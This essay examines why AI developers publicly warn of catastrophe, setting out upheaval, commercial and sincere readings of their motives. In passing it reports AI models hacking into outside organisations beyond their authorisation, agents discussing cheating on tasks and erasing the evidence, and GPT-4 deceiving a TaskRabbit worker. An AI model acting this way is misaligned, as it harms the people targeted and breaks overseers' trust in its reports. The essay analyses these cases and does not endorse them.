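# Why AI developers warn of catastrophe: whether they want upheaval, and what evidence could tell

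## What AI developers warn of and how their motives are read

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, warn in public that such models could put large numbers of people out of work, help a terrorist make a plague, escape human control or kill everyone. The best known labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. They keep building the models despite these warnings, and some observers conclude that they want the upheaval they predict. Others think the warnings are a sales pitch, or that the people at the labs are frightened but believe a rival would build the technology anyway. The disagreement matters because a legislator deciding how far to trust a lab's forecast or proposed rules needs some view of why the lab is speaking.

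### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

The fear that people will lose control of AI is older than the companies now developing it. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that artificial intelligence would eventually take control from humans. Less than a decade later, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. Both predictions appear in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC7.

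In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not specify how or when AI might cause extinction, or how likely that was. The signatories included the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with hundreds of researchers and public figures.

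Later warnings had all three. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from 26 January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought such a system might be one or two years away but could take much longer. He repeated his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also wrote that the odds of overcoming the risks were good if people acted decisively, and that he wanted to "jolt people awake". Much of this was familiar to anyone who had followed him. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

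By spring the labs were writing mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. OpenAI had described it in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, estimated at least a 60% chance that a model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. In its research agenda from the same week, the institute used the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a sudden, very fast run of such self-improvement, and proposed a fire drill in which lab leaders, boards and governments would rehearse their decisions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the agenda as both a serious admission and "a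 positioning play".

Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro followed on 4 June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May. They described three possible futures. Progress might stall, AI might do most of the development work while people still chose the direction, or AI might build its successors unaided. Clark and Favaro thought the second was the likely course, and they could not rule out that people would lose control of AI in the third. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

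OpenAI responded within days, predicting that self-improving AI would arrive by March 2028. But it treated this as a goal, an automated researcher that would speed up scientific discovery. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an Agence France-Presse report, covered the two announcements and added that both companies had said in early June that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares on the stock market.

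OpenAI's tone had become more pessimistic by September. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "extreme caution" was needed and that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That month the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in public protest, and the company's head of alignment science put the odds of AI killing humanity in the next decade at over 10%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He warned that without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together could be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months, as ABC7 reported. Altman wrote that weekend that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

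The warnings have become longer and more specific, with nearer dates, and they now come from ordinary employees as well as founders. Over the same years, the companies have grown far larger and have more to gain or lose from what the public believes. The chronology alone is therefore consistent with both growing alarm and commercial interest.

### The kinds of harm

"AI risk" covers several different events, and a motive that makes sense of one may make no sense of another.

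Job loss differs from the other harms because it would result from AI doing what its makers sell it to do. Amodei notes that when machines took over part of farm work, the remaining farmers produced and earned more, and that when machines took over nearly all of it, people moved to factory jobs that needed abilities they already had. He thinks this will probably not happen again, because AI is approaching the full range of human mental abilities and would also be good at the new jobs that normally replace old ones. He also expects very fast economic growth, perhaps 10 to 20% a year, and proposes heavier progressive taxation to spread the proceeds. A lab can foresee job loss, profit from its cause and welcome some of the result without contradicting itself. Someone who hoped for the end of wage labour could welcome nearly all of it. The charge of wanting upheaval fits job loss more easily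 than any other harm the labs name, and job loss is often the harm the public hears about first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed it first among Amodei's January warnings, although he begins with AI systems that act on their own and discusses the economy fourth.

Misuse means that a person uses a working model to do harm. Amodei describes two kinds: small groups might use AI to destroy, for instance by making a biological weapon, and governments or companies might use it to seize power. He includes AI companies among those that need watching. The distinction matters when judging a lab's motives. It is hard to see what a lab would gain from a customer's biological attack, and ABC7 reports that Anthropic disclosed in September that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. But the people who run a lab could benefit from a seizure of power.

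Loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm. The technical problem behind it is alignment, the task of getting an AI system to try to do what people consider right. Pachocki says the difficulty is generalisation: developers reward good behaviour in training, but nobody can be sure what a model will do in situations unlike those it was trained on. Clark and Favaro add that today's models misbehave rarely, but if models build their successors, small faults could compound from one generation to the next while people understand the models less and less. Some models have already exceeded their instructions. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests.

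Amodei rejects the argument from first principles that AI will inevitably, or even probably, seek power. He worries instead that a model might, for example, absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction in its training data, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else. A developer who hoped to direct a new society would have little reason to want any of this, because he would lose control too.

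Both misuse and loss of control could lead to human extinction. That would kill the developers and their families too, and would leave no human society, improved or otherwise. Anyone who wanted it would have to care about something other than human beings.

Some critics think all of these warnings focus on the wrong harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told Agence France-Presse that the real danger lies in present job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. That objection is about which harms deserve attention, so a person can accept it whatever they think of the labs' motives.

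### The senses of "accelerationism"

Wanting things to get worse so that something better can follow is an old political idea. The word "accelerationism" sometimes means this and sometimes nearly the opposite, so two people can agree that a lab is accelerationist but mean incompatible things.

The British theorist Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, and *A Marxist heresy?*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, notes that he meant it critically. He was criticising French thinkers of the 1970s, chiefly Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Marx had held that the real barrier to capitalist production was capital itself. On Noys's account, these thinkers replied that one should crash through the barrier by turning capitalism against itself. An essay in the art journal e-flux quotes his verdict that they practise an exotic variant of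 *la politique du pire*, the politics of the worst: if capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, then "the worse the better". In Eurozine's *Apocalypse tendency crisis*, Noys also objects that the strategy depends on a remnant of religious belief in providence, a trust that history is on our side and that the destruction will lead to something good.

The strategy has a precedent in Marx, who openly recommended harm as a means to revolution. Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, cites an 1848 speech in which Marx said he favoured free trade because it was destructive. Marx argued that it would push the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme and so hasten the revolution.

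Nick Land, the British philosopher who did the most with these ideas in the 1990s, dropped the revolution from them. In his account, capitalism and technology form a feedback loop that grows for its own sake, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He sees no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it. As the e-flux essay describes his view, humans become a drag on a planetary intelligence that is assembling itself, and can eventually be discarded. His is the version of accelerationism in which even human extinction might count as success. Human intentions matter little in this theory, since the process runs whether or not anyone wants it to.

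In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to reclaim the word "accelerationism" for the left in their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". The left accelerationists proposed to take over the existing machinery of production, finance and logistics and use it for collective ends, rather than make things worse until they break. Land calls their separation of technology from capitalism artificial and thinks the project has reverted to ordinary socialism. Noys (2025) agrees in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that little of it survives as a movement.

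Noys finds the word more active on the right. Violent far-right groups use it for attacks meant to provoke social conflict and bring down the existing order, and the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 devoted part of his manifesto to it. Noys compares their method to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, when far-right militants used violence to destabilise the state and encourage an authoritarian response. Of the word's current senses, this one is closest to the politics of the worst, because its adherents say they want the damage and act to cause it.

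Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began online in 2022 among pseudonymous writers, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and attracted well-known technology investors. Its adherents want AI sooner and with fewer rules because they expect it to reduce poverty, war and disease. In a *Science* editorial, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), Chinasa Okolo defines AI accelerationism as speeding up AI development without restraint "to drive radical societal change". The adherents want that change but deny that it would do harm, which separates them from the politics of the worst. They generally think the risk of extinction is negligible, and they call people who issue warnings like those of Amodei and Pachocki "doomers".

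A lab can therefore want rapid progress without wanting damage, as in OpenAI's plan of June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where pumps, refrigerators and electric light took over some of the hardest daily work. The company wanted its automated researcher within two years, and it argued that society would develop safeguards, as it had introduced seatbelts and speed limits for cars. Readers may find this complacent, but nothing in the plan depends on AI causing damage.

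Pachocki's September essay suggests that a developer can work fast while wishing the field would move more slowly. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the next paragraph, he denies that it would be right for researchers collectively to greatly accelerate the field, especially in the short term.

### Three readings of the warnings

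The upheaval reading is the claim that labs want the harms they warn of because those harms would bring about radical social change. Wanting a harm has to mean aiming at it, either as an end or as a means to that change. A lab that merely expects harm and builds AI anyway may deserve blame, but it does not fit this reading.

According to the commercial reading, labs warn of danger because the warnings help them sell, raise money, recruit or shape regulation. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would sideline its competitors, and the AI critic Gary Marcus calls both labs' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". Even if this reading is correct, the danger may be real, since a company can profit from a true warning.

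On the sincere reading, labs warn because they believe the warnings, and they keep building for reasons consistent with that belief. Amodei gives the usual reason, that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. Labs can be sincere and still be wrong about the danger or about the need to take part.

These motives are hard to separate in practice because one person can have several at once. Asked about the Anthropic Institute's agenda, Clark told Axios that the motive had always been to tell the whole story, and then that he was trying to get ahead of the next big question and "get Anthropic ahead of that". The first reason is a public duty and the second a competitive advantage, and he may well have meant both. Motives within a company are even more mixed. A safety researcher deeply worried about loss of control and a finance director preparing a share sale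 can approve the same essay for different reasons, and each may be only dimly aware of the other's. A person's attitude can also differ by the kind of harm. A founder could look forward to the end of office work, dread an engineered plague, and know that writing about either brings in customers.

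## The argument that developers want the upheaval they predict

The upheaval reading rests on an argument that critics seldom write out in full. In steps, it runs like this:

1. The people who run AI labs predict that AI will do severe harm.
2. They build the AI, and so bring the harm closer.
3. They hope for a transformed society on the far side of it.
4. Therefore they want the harm, as the way to that society.

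The labs' publications support most of the first three steps. Amodei predicts mass unemployment, his company keeps training more capable models, and he expects growth fast enough to remake the economy. But the fourth step does not follow. A government that builds a motorway can predict that people will die on it, cause those deaths by building it, and hope it makes the region richer, without wanting anyone to die. The argument also has to show that lab leaders think the new society depends on the harm, and that they build partly for that reason. A forecast of disaster does not establish this, even when it accompanies a forecast of abundance.

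Even job loss, the harm that best fits the charge that developers want upheaval, gives them no reason to want the harm itself. The wealth would come from what the machines produce, and laying people off would add nothing to it. To want the job losses, a founder would also have to believe that mass unemployment is useful, perhaps because it would force governments to replace wages with something better.

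### The golden city

Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor make the charge most bluntly. In an essay for the Guardian in April 2025, they wrote that the most powerful people in the world are preparing for its end, "an end they themselves are frenetically accelerating". The passages quoted in Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor on Building a Movement* name Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who owns an AI lab, xAI. Klein and Taylor also say the AI industry accepts the harm it does. They write that everyone in the industry knows it cannot build its "artificial mirror world" without sacrificing this one, because the technology consumes too much energy, water and minerals.

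The publisher's description of Klein and Taylor's book *End Times Fascism* (2026) goes further. It presents an alliance of religious fundamentalists, Silicon Valley billionaires and ethno-nationalists who expect a "cleansing cataclysm" and "welcome a future of shocks, scarcity and collapse". Welcoming a collapse is much closer to wanting it. But the description doesn't name any lab or quote anyone. Judging by the extract in Kirkus Reviews, the book's line about accelerating the end refers to all three groups together.

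In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), a podcast interview about the book, Klein gives the lab leader Sam Altman as an example of a dangerous pattern of thought in which "out of the worst things possible" comes a "glorious golden city". In her paraphrase, he says he is summoning a digital god, and he is willing to cover the world with data centres and worsen the climate crisis because utopia will follow. In this example, Altman accepts the climate damage for the sake of utopia, but the damage does not help bring utopia about.

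Taylor's account of the alliance suggests where the missing premise comes from. She told The Intercept that the religious fundamentalists want to hasten a violent Armageddon so that Jesus will return. In their doctrine, the destruction helps bring about the perfected world. She describes the technologists, by contrast, as exulting in the possibility that a superintelligence might take over. Both groups expect a crisis and then a perfected world, a sequence that Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* traces through religious prophecy and secular visions of a post-scarcity society. But Klein and Taylor's case against the technologists depends on a stronger claim, that both groups also believe the crisis brings about the perfected world.

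They also give two accounts of what these people hope for. One is the golden city, and the other is survival in a bunker. Klein told The Intercept that earlier fascism promised its followers something after the cataclysm, but that she and Taylor could not find this in the present kind, which was more about "bunkering down". *The end times will continue (until morale improves)*, Pothast's (2026) review of the book, reports that these elites have nothing to offer beyond "the fantasy of bunkered survival for a select few". If that is right, the third step of the argument fails for them. A billionaire who buys a refuge expects trouble and may care little about everyone else, but he plans to sit it out. A private island would also give him little protection from an AI that nobody controls.

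### Salvation

The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, collected some replies from Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior people at AI developers were generally more worried.

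Newport wonders why the labs put so much effort into what he considers the most hazardous kind of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could drop these agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", and guesses that the labs are driven instead by a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he borrows from the writer Adam Becker. He names Altman and Amodei among those it has influenced. He thinks they expect superintelligence either to heal the world or to destroy it, and in some sense see themselves as prophets.

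He admits that this is a guess. It depends on first ruling out money as the motive, and he gives no revenue figures. A company that sells agents has an obvious commercial reason to want them to work for longer without help. The title of his essay also turns a forecast into a threat, which is the move from the first step of the argument to the fourth. In the text, his charge is recklessness.

Newport's follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, makes the charge clearer. He writes that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race "tend to care less about the damage" they do on the way. His example is the break-in at Hugging Face. He says OpenAI took a common type of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies with poor containment, all to do well on a hacking test that it regarded as a milestone. He allows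 that a planned share sale may have added pressure, but conversations with people connected to the labs have persuaded him that futurist conviction matters more. This may well be a fair account of how some researchers think, but it describes people who disregard damage, whereas someone who thought the damage useful would pay close attention to it.

In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Liz Bucar (2026) also argues that technology leaders' beliefs about the ultimate future are shaping how they develop AI. Scholars of religion call such beliefs an eschatology, and a person can have one without being religious. "Your eschatology shapes your ethics," she writes in TIME, because what people believe is coming determines what they feel obliged to do now.

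That seems right, but people who share the belief can draw different obligations from it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 and has warned about the technology since. He also expects machines to become cleverer than people, but his stated purpose is different. "We're trying to wake people up," he told the National Catholic Reporter. In the same article, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, traces the grand hopes to fear. Baker says that when problems are frightening and complicated, people reach for a single solution to everything, and that in this case they have billions of dollars to act on it. On that account, they long for salvation because they want the harms to go away.

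Boucher and McAvan, two literary researchers at Deakin University in Australia, come closest among scholars to making the full argument. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, they name Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, among others, and look for these leaders' motives partly in their favourite novels. Iain M. Banks's Culture series portrays a society of leisure and plenty run by benevolent superintelligent machines. The society's secret service, Special Circumstances, does evil to bring about good. Boucher and McAvan think the books give technology leaders a ready-made justification for social dislocation now in return for abundance later.

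They add some arithmetic from longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10⁵⁸ digital minds could one day live in the universe. About 10¹⁰ people will be alive on Earth in the 2040s and 2050s. If every life counts equally, the living make up

10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 10⁻⁴⁸

of the total. Boucher and McAvan offer a picture of this fraction: imagine as many Earths as there are grains of sand on this one, and take a single drop from all their oceans. Seen this way, they argue, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches human ability across the board) becomes "a necessary evil", a sacrifice that the living make for the digital multitude.

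This supplies something like the missing premise, since it implies that almost any gain to the future would justify the suffering of people alive now. But the arithmetic gives a reason to tolerate harm along the way without showing that the harm helps. Unemployment for every living worker would count for almost nothing, while extinction, if it meant that the 10⁵⁸ lives never happened, would be the worst possible result. Adding even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would mean 10⁴⁹ fewer lives on average, a loss far larger than the present population. Someone who reasoned consistently from these numbers would accept almost any disruption, provided it added almost no risk of extinction.

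The evidence that lab leaders reason like this is thin. Boucher and McAvan quote Hassabis calling the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future" and Amodei calling its values "a winning strategy". In those quotations, both men praise the society at the end of the story, and neither endorses the dirty tricks. For Altman, they cite commentators who associate OpenAI's vision with the books. Boucher and McAvan concede that fiction does not determine what these men do, and describe it as a source of justifications. But people can justify a decision after making it, and they often justify harm they would rather have avoided.

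### Successors

But if the AI that replaces humanity counts among the 10⁵⁸, extinction need not be a loss, and a few people in and around the industry say so. David Price called them the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Landymore reports on in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, told Price that there was nothing sacred about human beings. If they were really holding the universe back, Sutton said, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. Larry Page, a co-founder and former chief executive of Google, argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humanity.

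In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Émile Torres distinguishes the belief that digital beings will replace biological ones from the belief that they should. Musk's remark that humanity looks like a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence is a prediction, and so is Altman's assumption that his brain will one day be uploaded to a computer. Page and Sutton go further and recommend the replacement. Torres thinks nearly everyone in Silicon Valley expects it to happen and many also believe it should.

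The missing premise hardly matters for people who accept the recommendation. They do not need to believe that the end of human rule would lead to something good, because they think that what takes over is itself good. Most of them would also deny that they want harm. Page expected that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome was "almost certain to be good". He would presumably call the replacement of humans by digital minds an inheritance, even if a parent would call it the death of her children.

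A person can accept humanity's replacement in principle and still want the labs to stop, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does. He has campaigned against building superintelligence, yet Torres quotes him as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike minds that cared about each other and enjoyed life. Yudkowsky added that people do not face this choice now, and he thinks nobody should build such systems soon. He objects to humanity being replaced by something worse.

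No one knows how many people hold such views. Price considered it "a niche position in the AI world", though one with influential believers, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Jaron Lanier, a founding figure in virtual reality, told him that the believers were few but held positions of great influence. In an earlier interview that Torres quotes, Lanier sounded less sure that they were rare. He said that he heard the opinion "quite a lot", and described young AI scientists at a lunch in Palo Alto who thought it unethical to have human babies, but he did not name them or their employers. *Why I am not a successionist* attributes a willingness to see humanity replaced by a better AI to a large fraction of the AI safety community, but this is an impression, not a survey finding. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium in New York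 in September 2025, where Faggella told a dissenting speaker that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". This remark suggests that the movement is small and that its members know it.

Even a view that few people hold can matter when so few people can build the most advanced models. Qureshi, summarising an interview about Silicon Valley's culture, reports the worry that a handful of people's private beliefs could settle questions for everyone, and that prominent figures do not even agree that humans should stay in control. But Landymore points out that Sutton does not run a large firm or design its models, and Page no longer runs Google. Their views also do not explain the warnings well, because someone who thinks humanity's replacement would be good has little reason to tell the public that it would be a catastrophe. Successionism could explain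 why a lab builds AI, but it would lead one to expect reassurance, and Amodei and Pachocki have been giving warnings instead.

### Whether anyone at a lab has said so

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, made a related charge in 2025 that warnings of mass unemployment served a political grab for power. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, is similarly suspicious. In Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he observes that "the loudest prophets of superintelligence" are building it, and that Altman casts OpenAI as the champion that must create a godlike intelligence so that somebody can restrain it. Both charges are about using fear to gain power, which doesn't require the upheaval to happen. If voters gave a lab or a government new powers because they expected to lose their jobs, the plan would have worked even if the layoffs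 never came.

None of these critics quotes a current lab leader or employee saying that the harms would be useful. The closest examples are second-hand, from Lanier's unnamed scientists, or come from people outside the leading labs. Qureshi describes the start-up Mechanize as part of a fashion for taglines such as "We're going to automate and replace all human labour". Mechanize openly wants something the labs list among the dangers, but it is advertising the automation, not the misery of the people replaced. Hubinger and Marks, the two employees whose words provoked Newport, were expressing fear.

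The lack of a confession is weak evidence against such a plan, because anyone who had one would have strong reason to hide it, and chief executives guard their words more carefully than retired founders do. But Sutton, Page and Faggella have all discussed the end of human rule under their own names, so the subject is not taboo in the industry. These critics would also have strong reason to publish a confession if they had one.

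### The case for letting harm happen

The belief that a harm can be worth having for its consequences has defenders in print, but they are philosophers who want to stop advanced AI.

In a 2025 paper, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argued that it might be better to let AI accidents happen and then use them to secure a ban on research that makes AI more capable. They reasoned that humanity may need such a ban to survive, but that the public is unlikely to support one until it has seen AI do harm. Safety work makes accidents rarer and milder, so on their argument it removes events that might persuade the public, and could raise the risk of the final catastrophe. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) set out and criticise this argument in *Automation and its Discontents*.

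Cappelen and Hawthorne had a different co-author, Josh Dever, for the thought experiment that makes this vivid. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine that you are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk. Chalk is a safety device, but here it will only help her climb higher before she falls, and a fall from higher up could kill her. You should refuse. The same reasoning applies to AI, they argue, if four premises are true:

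- A serious safety failure is certain to happen. For AI they define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure.
- One should not do something if one expects it to make things worse.

Together these claims imply that people should not make AI safer. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels do not grow more dangerous with time. Replying that safety measures make disasters less frequent does not rebut the argument, because the longer the wait for the next disaster, the more powerful AI will be when it happens.

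Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires fine control that causing damage does not. Mitigators accept that AI will fail and try to limit the harm. Holists also consider what happens after the first failure, since people may learn from it or the benefits of further AI development may outweigh it.

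The holists have found the thought experiment's weak point. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet stops climbing, but the AI industry may carry on after a small accident, as it did after the break-ins of July 2026, and then the small accident does not prevent a larger one. A small accident is worth having only if it stops AI development or at least changes how people do it. The thought experiment therefore depends on the other paper's political claim that accidents can produce a ban.

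Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that an AI accident would bring about a ban in time. An accident that kills a few people may look like a fixable glitch, especially if those who profit from AI describe it that way, and one that nearly kills everybody may come too late. There may be no accident between these extremes that could prompt a ban, because a dangerous model could behave well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. They also doubt that it is morally permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary.

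Their alternative is to use unemployment. If AI destroys jobs quickly, they argue, workers' movements in many countries could unite against it and force governments to ban frontier research, which would also protect humanity from extinction. Speed matters because gradual job loss gives governments time to calm discontent with small concessions, and leaves each redundant worker thinking that he should have learned new skills. They write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," so in the short run campaigners might support "accelerationist policies" and oppose measures that soften the effects of job loss, such as labour protections or a universal basic income.

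This is the politics of the worst, stated openly in a philosophy journal. The paper supplies the missing premise by treating the harm as a means and explaining how it would work. It also lists what could go wrong. Mass unemployment might increase the number of skilled people willing to use AI for atrocities, bring to power authoritarians who would be poor partners in a global ban, or raise the risk of nuclear war. The paper calls the strategy "ethically dubious" but less so than exploiting accidents, because society already lets firms replace workers with machines for profit. It describes exploiting accidents as closer to terrorism.

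Sterri and Skjelbred also argue that nobody will trust a campaigner against automation who did nothing to prevent it. The movement would therefore have to split, with some members speeding up automation while others organised the backlash, and it would probably fail if the public found out. A lab with a similar plan would also need to keep it secret, which makes the claim that developers want upheaval harder to test. It is less clear whether such a lab would issue warnings. Early warnings would spoil the plan by giving governments time to soften the shock. But Sterri and Skjelbred think that workers may also mobilise because they expect to lose their jobs, and a forecast from the head of a lab could help to create that expectation.

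Many people who fear AI reject this way of thinking, for two good reasons. The first is moral. A person who hopes for a disaster is hoping for what safety work exists to prevent, and the people who would die have not agreed to serve as an example. The second is that people can draw different lessons from the same disaster. After the Hugging Face break-in, Newport concluded that the labs had been negligent with one unusual kind of agent and that the likely result was more "cyber mayhem", while Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic were soon talking about extinction. An accident persuades people who already have some idea of what it would mean, and giving them that idea takes the same slow argument whether or not an accident happens. Without that argument, people may die in a disaster and the public may still draw the wrong lesson or none.

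### Warnings that speed AI whatever the speaker wants

Warnings could also bring the danger closer without anybody intending it. *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* ("Will AI kill us, and why are those who understand it best now the most afraid?"), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu in 2026, makes this argument. It borrows Nick Land's word "hyperstition" for a fiction that comes true because enough people believe it and put resources behind it. The essay argues that when a developer says superintelligence is near and terrifying, investors hear that it is near, and governments hear that a rival might get it first. Investors put in money, governments compete, and no company or country then dares to slow down. The essay concludes that such alarms do less to warn people about superintelligence than to summon it.

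The essay's main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release because it was so good at finding security holes. OpenAI released a similar model at almost the same time and, according to the essay, sold it as protection against AI attacks. As AI gets better at attacking, demand for defence grows, and a few companies supply both.

The story is plausible, but Huxiu offers little evidence that the warnings themselves attracted investment. Investors would have noticed a machine that could break into most software even if nobody at Anthropic had sounded frightened. The essay gives no figures for investment that came because of a warning. Warnings also provoke opposition. Hubinger's post led Newport to ask for congressional intervention and to praise a call to boycott both companies.

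Safety research provides a better documented case of the same kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, began as a way to align AI with human wishes. The researchers who worked on it may have wanted only to make AI safer, but Sterri and Skjelbred note that it was arguably crucial in making the models reliable enough to sell.

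If warnings do speed up AI development, that isn't evidence that developers want upheaval, because a frightened speaker and a scheming one would attract the same money. But a frightened speaker then has to choose between speeding up the race and leaving the public uninformed. The speaker's recommendation may make some difference. O'Sullivan argues that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Ending a warning with "and somebody will build it anyway" encourages that acceptance, whereas demanding a stop at least keeps the question open.

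## Two other explanations: commercial advantage and real fear

Anyone who doubts that labs want an upheaval needs another explanation for why a company would tell the public that its product might kill them. The cynical explanation is that the warning helps the company commercially. It might make the product sound powerful, draw attention away from other complaints, attract staff, or lead to rules that hold back competitors, which critics call regulatory capture. These are separate claims, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

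### Danger as a selling point

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to convince investors that they own the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could kill everyone sounds very powerful. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He does not accuse anyone of lying, and on his account the warning works as an advertisement even if the danger is real and the speaker means it.

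Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks their theory mistakes a way of speaking for a fact. Researchers find it useful to describe a language model as having goals, though in his view it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In the theory of AI takeover, those goals become real causes that can produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Anyone who accepts that step credits the lab with building something close to a mind.

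A story about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how a warning about a product can also make it look impressive. The story comes from the model's system card, a document about training and failures that labs publish voluntarily. GPT-4 had claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares this account with transcripts of the test, which show that researchers had told the model to hire someone through TaskRabbit, given it a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track. The essay guesses that OpenAI left these details out of the system card because such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

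The omission supports the commercial reading, because it made the model look more independent than it was. But the motive is still a guess, and the model did invent the bad eyesight. The researchers' prompting also played a smaller part in later incidents. Nobody authorised the break-in at Hugging Face, and *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, some about cheating on their tasks and erasing the evidence.

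OpenAI's Sam Altman has also accused Anthropic, a rival, of fear-based marketing over its Mythos model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. A competitor's accusation is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it does suggest that the head of a leading lab thinks fear can help sell AI.

Still, warning of danger is an indirect way to advertise a technology's power. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. McCarthy got his money with a grand name and without frightening anyone. A lab today could promote its AI by talking about cures for disease without mentioning the risk of a plague.

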